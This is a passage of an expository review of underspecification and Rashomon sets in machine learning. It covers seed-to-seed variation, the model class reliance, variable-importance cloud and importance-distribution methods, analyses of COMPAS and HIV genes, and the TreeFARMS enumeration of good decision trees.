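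Language models varied in a similar way. The team pretrained five copies of BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model, from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but in sentences about people's jobs, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar results, so fine-tuning had not erased the differences from pretraining.

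### How much of the spread is real?

Networks trained with different seeds usually differ slightly in accuracy, even on ordinary test data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) tested whether those differences are real by training a small image classifier 60,000 times and splitting the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, he estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points between runs.

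On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, the figure was 0.257 points. Jordan's results support the main claim of 2020, that networks with almost equal accuracy on familiar data differ on unfamiliar data. The size of the difference depends on the data, though, and 0.257 points is about a tenth of what D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated images.

His results also change how to interpret the weak correlations between held-out accuracy and stress-test performance. If the held-out differences between seeds are nearly all noise, they can't predict stress-test performance, even if each network behaves consistently on new data. Either way, an analyst can't find the more robust network by picking the one with the highest test score.

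Jordan found an exception in the larger version of BERT, which D'Amour and colleagues had used. When he fine-tuned it on a small dataset of sentence pairs, the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller version. When training is this unstable, the runs do not produce equally accurate models, so researchers have to check accuracy before they attribute differences in behaviour to underspecification.

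### Does higher accuracy carry over?

Across many models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In the table, for example, BiT does better than ResNet-50 on every row. But this pattern compares models whose held-out accuracy differs by many points, so it is compatible with underspecification, where models with the same held-out accuracy can differ in how robust they are to shifted data.

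Two papers also question the pattern itself. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the pattern to benchmarks that leave out the harmful kind of shift, in which a shortcut that worked in training becomes misleading. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a positive correlation over a whole benchmark can hide coherent groups of examples in which the correlation does not hold. Their method searches for such groups, so it shows that they exist but not how often such examples would come up when a model is in use.

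### Larger pretrained models

There is less evidence about larger models, because every repetition means training the model again. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes, and identified some runs as outliers. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, not many more than BERT.

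Larger language models may make more reproducible predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differed between models trained with different random seeds, at successive stages of training. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. Only the larger models later converged again. Agreement was better for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. The study didn't test the models on text chosen to expose their differences.

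Fine-tuning can still bring back large differences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any tested change to the data or training recipe. All three reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. Three runs of one configuration give only a rough idea of the spread. Because accuracy varied, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, but it shows that changing the seed can alter some behaviours of a large model and leave others the same. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates predictive multiplicity after fine-tuning with two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

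### Training models to differ

Training with different random seeds can fail to reveal any underspecification. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each tile alone was enough to determine the correct label, so there were at least four equally good ways to do the task. Networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting weights always used the handwritten digit. On images where only one of the other tiles was informative, these networks did no better than chance. Identically trained networks can therefore fail alike even when the data and the task don't conflict, because the training procedure always leads them to use the easiest feature.

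To find the other solutions, Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and penalised them for being sensitive to the same features. They measured sensitivity by a network's input gradient, which shows how its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty for two networks is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are at right angles. With this penalty alone, each network relied on a few isolated pixels, so they added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. With both penalties and some further fine-tuning, a group of eight networks included one that was 91% accurate when only the house number was informative, and others that reached 81% with the clothing and 67% with the vehicle. Networks trained directly on each test reached 92%, 81% and 69%.

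The method also worked for recognising tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. The standard classifier was 68.4% accurate on images from the test hospitals, and the best of the new ones reached 82.5%. Getting that gain requires knowing which classifier to pick. The best one couldn't be identified from accuracy on the training hospitals, and the classifier that did best at the validation hospitals was usually not the best at the test hospitals. Teney and colleagues calculate that labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose well.

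Averaging the models is not a reliable alternative to choosing one. Simple averaging failed completely on the four-tile images, and D'Amour and colleagues had already warned that an average over good models includes some that generalise badly.

### Constraining a model with clinical knowledge

When no data from the new setting exist, the extra information has to come from people who know the subject. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. Their boosted trees predicted from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival. The team settled on nine features for which a higher value should never improve a patient's chance of survival if everything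 else stays the same. These included age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood.

The unconstrained model's predictions broke this rule. Predicted survival rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage or PSA increased, even at values that many patients had, although the model was trained on more than 68,000 patients. Vallon and colleagues then trained a second model, constrained to follow the rule for all nine features. Both models had an AUC of 0.77. The team repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy with training sets of 100 or 200 patients and did not change it with larger ones. The gap between the two models' predictions and attributions narrowed as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero.

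This fits the prediction that a constraint doesn't lower accuracy when fitting the data doesn't require anything it forbids. Rules that contradicted clinical knowledge did lower accuracy. But the equal AUCs are not evidence that the nine rules are true, and neither is the constrained model's smoothly falling survival curve, because the clinicians' rules built in that shape. The study also didn't test whether the constrained model does better in other hospitals or later years.

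Some of the irregular behaviour may involve combinations of features that no real patient has. To draw the survival curves, the team set every test patient's tumour stage to each value in turn and left the other features unchanged. One of those features, the overall stage group, depends partly on tumour stage, so changing tumour stage alone produces some of these combinations. The training data contain no direct evidence about them.

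The team also showed six clinicians the attributions from both models for 216 patients, without saying how the models differed, and asked which prediction was better. The more the two models' attributions differed, the more often the clinicians chose the constrained model (p = 0.031). Only one clinician reviewed each patient's case, so the experiment can't show how often two clinicians would have agreed.

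## How far can a variable's importance vary among good models?

Comparing a few equally accurate models can show that their explanations differ, but not how much they could differ. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed finding the models in a Rashomon set that depend on a variable the least and the most. Their method gives an interval for the variable's importance that doesn't depend on which good model an analyst fits.

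### Model reliance and model class reliance

The calculation starts with a single model f. Pick two cases at random and predict the outcome of one from its own values for every variable except x1, whose value comes from the other case. The average loss over all such pairs, e_switch, is the model's loss when x1 carries no information about the outcome. If e_orig is the model's ordinary expected loss, its model reliance on x1 is

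MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Some later papers subtract the two losses instead of dividing them, so that a model that ignores x1 has a reliance of 0 instead of 1. Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

[ MCR−(ε), MCR+(ε) ] = [ lowest MR(f), highest MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

For a linear model with weights β1 and β2 and squared error, Fisher and colleagues derive a simple formula:

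MR(f) = 1 + 2·β1·( Cov(y, x1) − β2·Cov(x1, x2) ) / e_orig(f)

In the two-predictor example, where the predictors have a correlation of 0.95 and both true weights are 0.5, Cov(y, x1) is 0.975. The best model's reliance on x1 is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.5 × (0.975 − 0.475) / 1 = 1.5. Reliance on x1 is 1 + 2 × 0.975 / 1.025, or about 2.9, for the model that uses only x1, and 1.0 for the model that uses only x2. These two models are the extremes among linear models within 0.025 of the lowest loss, so reliance on x1 ranges from 1.0 to 2.9.

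If the correlation were 0.5, the best model's reliance would still be 1.5, but the interval at the same tolerance would run only from about 1.3 to 1.7. An analyst who computed only the best model's reliance could not tell the two situations apart.

### Reading the interval

If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model depends on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Neither conclusion follows for x1, whose interval runs from 1.0 to 2.9.

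When the intervals for single variables are wide, scrambling several variables together can give a narrower one. In the example, if we move the values of x1 and x2 together from one case to another, every model within the same tolerance has a reliance on the pair of between 2.6 and 3.2. Good predictions therefore require at least one of the two variables, but the data don't determine how much a model should rely on each. The joint interval also guards against concluding from the separate intervals that both variables can be dropped. Each separate interval has a lower end of 1.0, so an analyst can drop either variable, but a model that drops both has a loss of 1.975.

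The interval also depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Lowest reliance on x1 | Highest reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 2.29 |
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.69 |

(Lower ends slightly below 1 appear as 1.00.) At a tolerance of 0.01, every good model uses x1 at least a little. That stops being true at about 0.024, which is the extra loss of the best model without x1. A claim that a variable is necessary therefore needs a stated tolerance, and preferably the tolerance at which the claim would fail.

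### Computing the two ends

A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, so finding the extremes is an optimisation problem. For the lower end, Fisher and colleagues choose a number γ and find the smallest value, m, that γ·e_orig(f) + e_switch(f) takes anywhere in the class. No model's scrambled loss can then be less than m − γ·e_orig(f). Dividing by e_orig(f) shows that, as long as m is not negative, every model with a loss of at most c satisfies

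MR(f) ≥ m/c − γ

A binary search finds the γ that makes this limit as tight as possible, and a similar search gives an upper limit.

The lower end is usually easier to compute. Under mild conditions γ never has to be negative, so each step of the search amounts to fitting a model to a larger, reweighted dataset. For the upper end, the search has to minimise the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the scrambled loss, and this subtraction can create several separate low points even if the original problem had only one. Linear models with squared error avoid this difficulty because both losses are quadratic in the weights. The same is true of kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases and can therefore fit curves and interactions. If the size of the weights is limited, each step becomes a quadratic problem with one quadratic constraint, which standard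 methods can solve.

For neural networks, no method is guaranteed to find even the lowest ordinary loss, so none is guaranteed to find the ends of the interval. A search can still find good models with high or low reliance. The interval extends at least as far as these models, and may extend further. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision. The method applies to networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples.

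Sparse models are easier to search. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) computed exact intervals for variable importance on four datasets from complete lists of good trees. Intervals computed from samples of 1%, 5% and 25% of the trees approached the exact ones as the samples grew. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports the lowest, average and highest reliance over 1,000 saved logistic regressions, fitted to simulated data with 1,000 strongly correlated features. It measures reliance by deleting a feature's contribution to the prediction instead of scrambling the feature.

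An interval computed from a sample also has sampling error. A model that is good in the population may do badly in the sample, and the sample gives only an estimate of each model's reliance. Fisher and colleagues prove that widening the tolerance and adding a margin to each end produces an interval that very probably contains the true one. The extra tolerance is

2B·√( ln(3/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of cases, δ is the accepted probability of error at each end, and B is the most by which a model's loss on one case can differ from the reference model's. With an error rate as the loss, B is 1, so 1,000 cases and a δ of 5% require about nine extra percentage points of error. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically wide. They use the theory to justify the sample interval as an estimate, and measure its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation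 on datasets drawn with replacement from the original cases.

### From good models to the source of the data

Model class reliance describes models, but a scientist usually wants to know about the process that produced the data. The interval includes that process's reliance on x1 if at least one good model in the class has the same reliance on x1 as the function that gives the true average outcome for each combination of variable values. This condition is weaker than requiring the class to contain that function, because a model can have the right reliance on x1 and be wrong in other ways.

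The true reliance has a causal meaning if x1 records whether a patient received a treatment, the other variables account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient had some chance of either option. Fisher and colleagues show that the reliance then depends on the size of the treatment's effect and on how much it varies between patients. If half the patients received the treatment, it raised everyone's outcome by 1, and the remaining variance was 1, the reliance would be 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if the effect were +1 for half of each group, treated and untreated, and -1 for the rest, so you can't tell from a treatment's importance whether it helps.

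To test what happens when the model class is wrong, the team simulated outcomes with a curved relationship to two predictors and analysed them with linear models. At moderate curvature, intervals from a standard bootstrap of the single best model began to miss the true reliance too often, while those from model class reliance still covered it at the intended rate of 95%. With more curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Model class reliance gave more protection than the bootstrap, but its intervals were typically two to four times as wide.

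### The COMPAS study

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is proprietary. Their models predicted its score for violent recidivism, not whether people were rearrested. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, listed in the records as African-American or Caucasian. They used 500 cases to set up a class of kernel regressions and fit a reference model, and the other 2,873 to compute the intervals. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated loss.

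They scrambled the variables in two groups, one with race and sex, and the other with age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

| Variables scrambled together | Reference model's reliance | Model class reliance | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

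Scrambling race and sex raises the loss by at most 56% in any good model from this class. The increase is only 9% for the reference model, so an analyst who looked only at that model could not have known how much a good model could depend on race and sex. Every good model depends more on the second group of variables than on the first, although the bootstrap intervals overlap slightly. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest role in the score.

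To extend this conclusion to COMPAS itself, they assume that some good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on substitutes missing from the data. Nobody can check this assumption without access to the COMPAS formula. The corresponding assumption for the second group of variables is doubtful at the upper end, because no model in the class, accurate or not, can have a reliance above 3.61, and COMPAS could depend on those variables more than that.

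The grouping of variables also matters. Arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than rates of offending, so a person's prior record can carry information about race. The study counts that information with the second group of variables, so a model can rely little on recorded race and sex and still produce scores that differ systematically by race.

### Impossible cases

Scrambling one of two correlated variables produces cases that rarely or never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Scrambling the pregnancy values means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the two-predictor example, if both predictors are normally distributed, x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.95 in only about 0.3% of real cases, but in half of the cases after scrambling.

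Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended linearly on ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. In linear models, all the features ranked correctly. The rankings differed because the models extrapolate differently. A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, but a forest has no data about the impossible cases, so it predicts them using averages from distant cases. Those predictions can change when a feature changes, even if the feature is irrelevant. The figure of 2.9 therefore correctly describes the linear model ŷ = x1, but a similar figure might not correctly describe a forest.

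The problem can be worse for model class reliance than for the reliance of a single model. Two flexible models can agree on every real case and differ on impossible ones. A search for the highest reliance will find the model with the largest errors on the impossible cases, since those errors don't increase its ordinary loss. Limits on the model class, such as the one on the kernel regressions in the COMPAS study, reduce this effect but don't remove it.

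Fisher and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and proposed conditional model reliance, which scrambles x1 only among cases with the same values for the other variables. This avoids impossible cases, but it changes the measure to how much a model depends on information that only x1 carries. In the two-predictor example, the best model's conditional reliance on x1 is 1.05. The interval at a tolerance of 0.025 shrinks from 1.0–2.9 to 1.0–1.1, so x2 could supply nearly all of what x1 contributes to any good model.

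In real data, few cases match exactly on every other variable, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting x1 from the other variables and scrambling only the prediction errors. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can still create impossible values. For example, if two variables range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95, adding a scrambled error to a prediction near 1 can give a value above 1. Rudin is an author of both papers, and the later one describes importance measures that use unrestricted scrambling as flawed. It proposes converting each variable to a normal scale by rank, scrambling the errors there and converting back, which keeps every value within the observed range. The new cases are guaranteed to follow the original distribution only if the converted variables are jointly normal.

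### Variable importance clouds

Separate intervals also don't show which importance values can occur together in the same good model. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, represent good models as a cloud of points, where each point's coordinates are a model's reliance on each variable. In the two-predictor example, the cloud includes the points (1.0, 2.9), (1.5, 1.5) and (2.9, 1.0), but nothing near (1.0, 1.0), because no good model ignores both variables. With more than two variables, these trade-offs appear as downward slopes when the cloud is plotted for one pair of variables at a time.

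For linear models with uncorrelated features, the cloud is an ellipsoid with its axes parallel to the coordinate axes, and correlation distorts this shape. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin approximate the Rashomon set by sampling. They draw random weights around the best model, discard any whose loss is too high, and fit an ellipsoid to the rest. They then sample from a slightly larger ellipsoid and repeat the process until the boundary stops changing. For decision trees with yes-or-no features, they start from the best tree and reverse its predictions for different kinds of case, beginning with the reversals that add the fewest errors.

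Dong and Rudin applied this method to predicting whether 7,214 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. Some good logistic regressions ignored race, while others relied on it by up to about 1.05. Reliance on prior record reached about 1.13, but was only 1.025 to 1.075 among the models that relied most on race. Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to be important only when prior record is not. This overstates the pattern a little, because even the models that relied most on race made some use of prior record, and the slope in their plot is slight. The data do show that a good model's dependence on race is not evidence that accurate prediction requires race.

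The results changed with the model class. Prior record was the most important variable in both the logistic regressions and the trees, but gender mattered less than age in the regressions and more than age in the trees. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares clouds drawn from several model classes with clouds drawn from trees alone. In one of its tasks, a neural network appears to predict perfectly, so trees that count as good among trees may not count as good in the wider class. Claims about "all good models" therefore apply only to the classes that the analyst searched.

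For some variables, the range is narrow enough to show roughly how much any good model in the class relies on them. In a survey on whether drivers would accept a coffee shop coupon, reliance on a person never drinking coffee ranged from 1.19 to 1.31, and reliance on sunny weather was 1.00 throughout. Reliance on having no urgent destination ranged from 1.06 to 1.16. The model at the bottom of that range had a loss about 3% higher than the best model's and relied slightly more on several other variables. An analyst who distrusts the survey's answers about urgency could decide whether that trade is worthwhile.

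Dong and Rudin also sampled 417 logistic regressions that distinguish cats from dogs using features from a pretrained image network. They chose four models with different patterns of variable importance and, for each one, adjusted the same photograph of a dog to make the model more confident that it showed a dog. With two of the models, something like a second dog's head appeared above the animal's body, and with the other two, an eye appeared there. This example uses only one photograph, so it doesn't measure how often the models differ.

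### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The model class reliance interval can change greatly with the sample, although it was meant to free conclusions from the choice of a single model. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap datasets from 124 simulated cases and found every good sparse decision tree for each dataset. The number of good trees per dataset ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. For one variable, the interval was −0.1 to 0.33 in one dataset and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. Analysts with these two datasets would have reached opposite conclusions about whether every good model needs the variable.

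Two features of the method make it unstable. A small change in the data can move many models across the boundary of the Rashomon set, and each end of the interval depends on a single extreme model. The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) uses all the good models from many resampled datasets instead. For variable j and any level of importance k, it is

RID_j(k) = average, over resampled datasets, of the share of good models whose importance for j is at most k

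Each dataset has equal weight, whether it yields ten good models or ten thousand. A model that is good in many of the datasets contributes many times, so models that appear only by chance have less influence. An analyst can use the full distribution to calculate an average importance, a range for the middle half of the models, or the probability that the importance is above zero.

The number of resamples needed follows from a standard inequality. To estimate RID_j(k) to within t, with a probability of error of at most δ, requires

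B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

datasets, or 738 for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the error from using a finite number of resamples. To connect the result to the real process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models whose losses resemble the true model's also resemble it in importance. The two-predictor example shows how far apart the two can be at a fixed tolerance: ŷ = x1 is only 2.5% worse than the truth, but its reliance on x1 is 2.9 instead of 1.5.

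The team tested RID on four simulated problems with known answers. RID separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones perfectly, but so did four of the competing methods. In a harder test, the team checked whether the range computed from one dataset contained a variable's importance to the true model on 500 new datasets. RID's ranges did so 95% of the time, while every competing method missed at least one variable almost completely. The team also measured how much the ranges from 50 independent datasets overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the problems with noise, RID's median score was 0.69, while importance clouds and model class reliance scored below 0.55.

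Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected human cells. They used 14,614 of the 74,031 cells available from two donors, half with high activity and half with low, and kept the 100 variables that best predicted activity individually. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier work had connected with HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. Three other highly ranked genes were already known to be linked to the virus, which is some reassurance that the method finds real associations.

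The paper's figures don't support its treatment of the result as strong evidence that good models need LINC00486. On average, more than a fifth of the good trees got no benefit from the gene. Model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the resampled datasets, so almost every dataset had a good model that could do without it. RID measures how common reliance on the gene is among good models, while model class reliance tests whether all good models rely on it. A high share of good models relying on the gene is a reason to study it in the laboratory, which was the team's purpose, but it is not evidence that good models need the gene.

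A share also depends on how the analyst counts models. If the class contains many slightly different trees that all use one gene, the gene's share rises even though the trees give much the same explanation. There are infinitely many linear models, so their share is a share of volume, which depends on how the analyst measures volume in the space of weights. The Rashomon ratio has the same weakness.

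### Variables that nobody measured

All these methods consider only the variables in the dataset, and an omitted variable can change the importance of the others. If nobody had measured x2 in the two-predictor example, the best model's reliance on x1 would have been about 2.9 instead of 1.5. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, found a similar effect in the FICO credit data. The share of a person's accounts that carry a balance appeared important when it was the only feature, but its interval included zero once the models could use other features.

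The UNIVERSE method calculates limits on the importance a variable would have if nothing relevant were missing. Suppose default depends on the recorded features and on income, which nobody recorded. For each level of income, the true relationship reduces to a sub-model that uses only recorded features. The analyst can't identify these sub-models, but can assume that each would have a loss of at most ε_unobs if applied to everyone in the data. They would then all belong to the set of models with a loss of at most ε_unobs, and the analyst can compute that set from the recorded features alone. The variable's importance in every sub-model would therefore lie between its lowest and highest importance in that set.

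One correction remains, because each sub-model is true only for people at its own level of income. A variable may matter more or less to a sub-model's accuracy among those people than among everyone else. The analyst therefore has to supply a second number, τ, which limits this difference. With α as an allowance for sampling error, the final interval is

[ lowest importance − τ − α, highest importance + τ + α ]

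where the search also uses a threshold somewhat above ε_unobs, to allow for sampling error in the losses and for the penalties that tree-finding algorithms put on large trees.

To test the method, the team split each of four real datasets in half and fitted a different tree to each half. They replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions, so that they knew the true answer and the half a case came from was an important variable. They then hid that variable. With all the corrections, the intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials, and without them coverage could fall well below 80%. The team gave the method the true values of ε_unobs and τ, which an analyst with real data has to guess, so the tests confirm only that the mathematics works when those values are right.

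A more useful question is therefore how large ε_unobs can be before a conclusion fails. In the FICO data, Donnelly and colleagues found that every near-optimal sparse tree relied on the outside risk estimate, a score that lenders often pay for. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. Even with τ set to zero, the lower limit on the score's importance reached zero once the threshold rose to 32%. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score. Their calculation shows that the recorded data don't rule this out, but it doesn't show that a suitable feature exists.

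The claim about every near-optimal tree also holds only for trees. In the earlier comparison on the same data, logistic regression and the two-layer additive model barely used the score, with no features added to the dataset.

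## Can all the good models be listed?

For linear regression, a single inequality describes every good model exactly. Let X be the table of predictor values, with a row for each of n cases and a column for each predictor. Let β̂ be the least-squares weights and β any other weights. The errors of the least-squares fit have no linear relationship left with any predictor, so changing the weights from β̂ to β adds exactly (β − β̂)ᵀ(XᵀX/n)(β − β̂) to the mean squared error. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is therefore

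(β − β̂)ᵀ(XᵀX/n)(β − β̂) ≤ ε

which is a solid ellipsoid centred on β̂. If the predictors are standardised, XᵀX/n is the table of their correlations. Its eigenvectors give the directions of the ellipsoid's axes, and each axis has a half-length of √(ε/eigenvalue). A small eigenvalue means that moving the weights in that direction barely changes the predictions.

In the two-predictor example, the correlation of 0.95 gives eigenvalues of 1.95 and 0.05, so the ellipse of good weights is long and thin. In general, a long axis is a trade-off between variables that the data don't determine at the chosen tolerance. The trade-off can involve more than two variables, for instance when one predictor is nearly the sum of two others.

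The ellipsoid also gives the range of each weight among the good models:

β̂_j ± √( ε / (1 − R_j²) )

where R_j² is the share of predictor j's variance that the other predictors account for. In the example R² is 0.9025, so at a tolerance of 0.025 each weight can be anywhere from about 0 to 1. There is no need to list any models. With 20 predictors, 20 weights, 210 distinct entries of the matrix and the tolerance define the whole set, and an analyst can test any model by putting its weights into the inequality.

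### Searching through decision trees

Decision trees have no such formula. A tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction at each leaf. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, far too many to check one by one. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every good tree by proving that large groups of trees contain none. It scores a tree by

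objective = error rate + λ × number of leaves

and keeps every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove one percentage point of error to pay for itself.

The score includes a penalty for each leaf, so trees that count as equally good can differ noticeably in accuracy. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 30% of cases. Its score is 0.35, and an ε of 10% admits trees that score up to 0.385, including five-leaf trees with 33.5% error and two-leaf trees with 36.5% error.

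TreeFARMS first uses an existing algorithm to find the best tree, which fixes the threshold. It then builds trees piece by piece, assuming at each step that the unfinished parts will classify every case correctly. If the errors in the finished leaves plus the penalty already exceed the threshold, it discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it. A tighter limit also counts errors that no tree can avoid. If ten patients have identical features and three of them are ill, every tree will misclassify at least three of them.

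The algorithm saves work in two other ways. After a split, it can solve the two groups of cases separately, because the tree's objective is the sum of their objectives. It also solves each group only once, since different splits can lead to the same group. For example, splitting on sex and then age can give the same group of women over 50 as splitting on age and then sex.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 patients have the following symptoms, and that λ = 0.01 and ε = 10%.

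| Symptoms | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 36 |
| A only | 10 | 7 |
| B only | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 |

A tree that splits on A first divides the patients into 50 with A and 50 without. For the patients with A, a leaf that predicts illness makes 7 errors and adds 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08 to the objective. Splitting this group on B would not change any prediction, and TreeFARMS leaves out such splits. For the patients without A, a leaf that predicts health makes 10 errors and adds 0.11. Splitting this group on B reduces the errors to 8 but needs two leaves, which together add 0.10. The two complete trees have objectives of 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.19 and 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18.

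For trees that split on B first, the group with B adds 0.09 to the objective as a leaf. The group without B adds 0.12 as a leaf, or 0.09 if the tree also splits on A. The two trees therefore have objectives of 0.21 and 0.18. A tree with no splits has an objective of 0.48. The lowest objective is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.198, so three trees are good enough.

The algorithm can reject the tree that uses only B before finishing it. Once "no B" is a leaf, the tree has 11 errors. At least 8 more are unavoidable among patients with B, 4 among those with both symptoms and 4 among those with B only. The two leaves add 0.02, so the objective is at least 0.11 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.21. Without counting the unavoidable errors, the lower bound would be 0.13 and the search would have to continue.

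Two of the three good trees express the same rule. Both predict illness for anyone with either symptom, and they differ only in which question comes first. Counting good trees therefore overstates the number of different sets of predictions. All three trees use A, but if ε rises to 20%, the tree that uses only B joins the set, and then neither symptom is necessary for a good tree.

### Storing the list

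With n cases, the error rate can take only n + 1 values, so a large set contains many subtrees with the same objective. TreeFARMS stores these together by keeping one entry per objective value for each group of cases. Each entry points to the pairs of smaller entries that produce it.

Xin and colleagues illustrate the reduction in work with a split that divides ten cases in half. One half has five possible subtrees with three different objective values, and the other has three subtrees with two different values. There are 15 combinations of subtrees but only six sums to check. Five of the sums are within the threshold, and they represent 14 trees. Each entry also includes the number of trees it represents, so an analyst can draw good trees at random without writing out the full list. On the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 15%, that list would have about 10¹² trees.

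### How many good trees there are

Xin and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on ten datasets and gave several other methods about the same time to find good trees. The table shows five of the datasets, with counts calculated from the reported times and rates. "Resampling" means fitting ordinary trees, which are built one split at a time, to random subsets of the data. All rows use λ = 0.01, and ε is 10% except for the voting records, where it is 15%.

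| Dataset | Cases | Time | Good trees | Found by random forest | Found by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 6,907 | 3 seconds | 265,000 | 200 | 140 |
| Monk2 (artificial puzzle) | 169 | 46 seconds | 106 million | 0 | 9 |
| Coffee House (coupon survey) | 3,816 | 82 seconds | 12 million | 210 | 55 |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 64 minutes | 81,000 | 12,000 | 200 |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 17 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

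On COMPAS, the random forests found less than 0.1% of the good trees. Most of the trees they produced weren't good enough to be in the set; in one run, 196 of 767 distinct trees were. Fitting optimal trees to resampled data found even fewer good trees, about six on COMPAS, because it kept returning the same ones. Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set. On FICO, however, random forests found about 15% of the good trees.

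The list is complete only for trees built from the yes-or-no features the analyst supplies. For the COMPAS data, the TreeFARMS team converted age into four such features: under 21, under 23, under 26 and under 46. A good tree that splits on whether someone is under 30 is therefore not on the list. For the coupon surveys, the team kept only the 15 features that were most important in a set of boosted trees, so another model influenced which features the listed trees could use.

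A complete list does cover some changes in the data. If an analyst removes k of the n cases, the best tree for the remaining cases is certain to be in the original set as long as

ε ≥ 2k / (n × lowest objective)

If the lowest objective is 0.35, a list made with an ε of about 6% includes the best tree for the data left after removing any 1% of cases. Someone who cleaned the data slightly differently might choose another tree, but it would already be on the list.

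### Listing trees from best to worst

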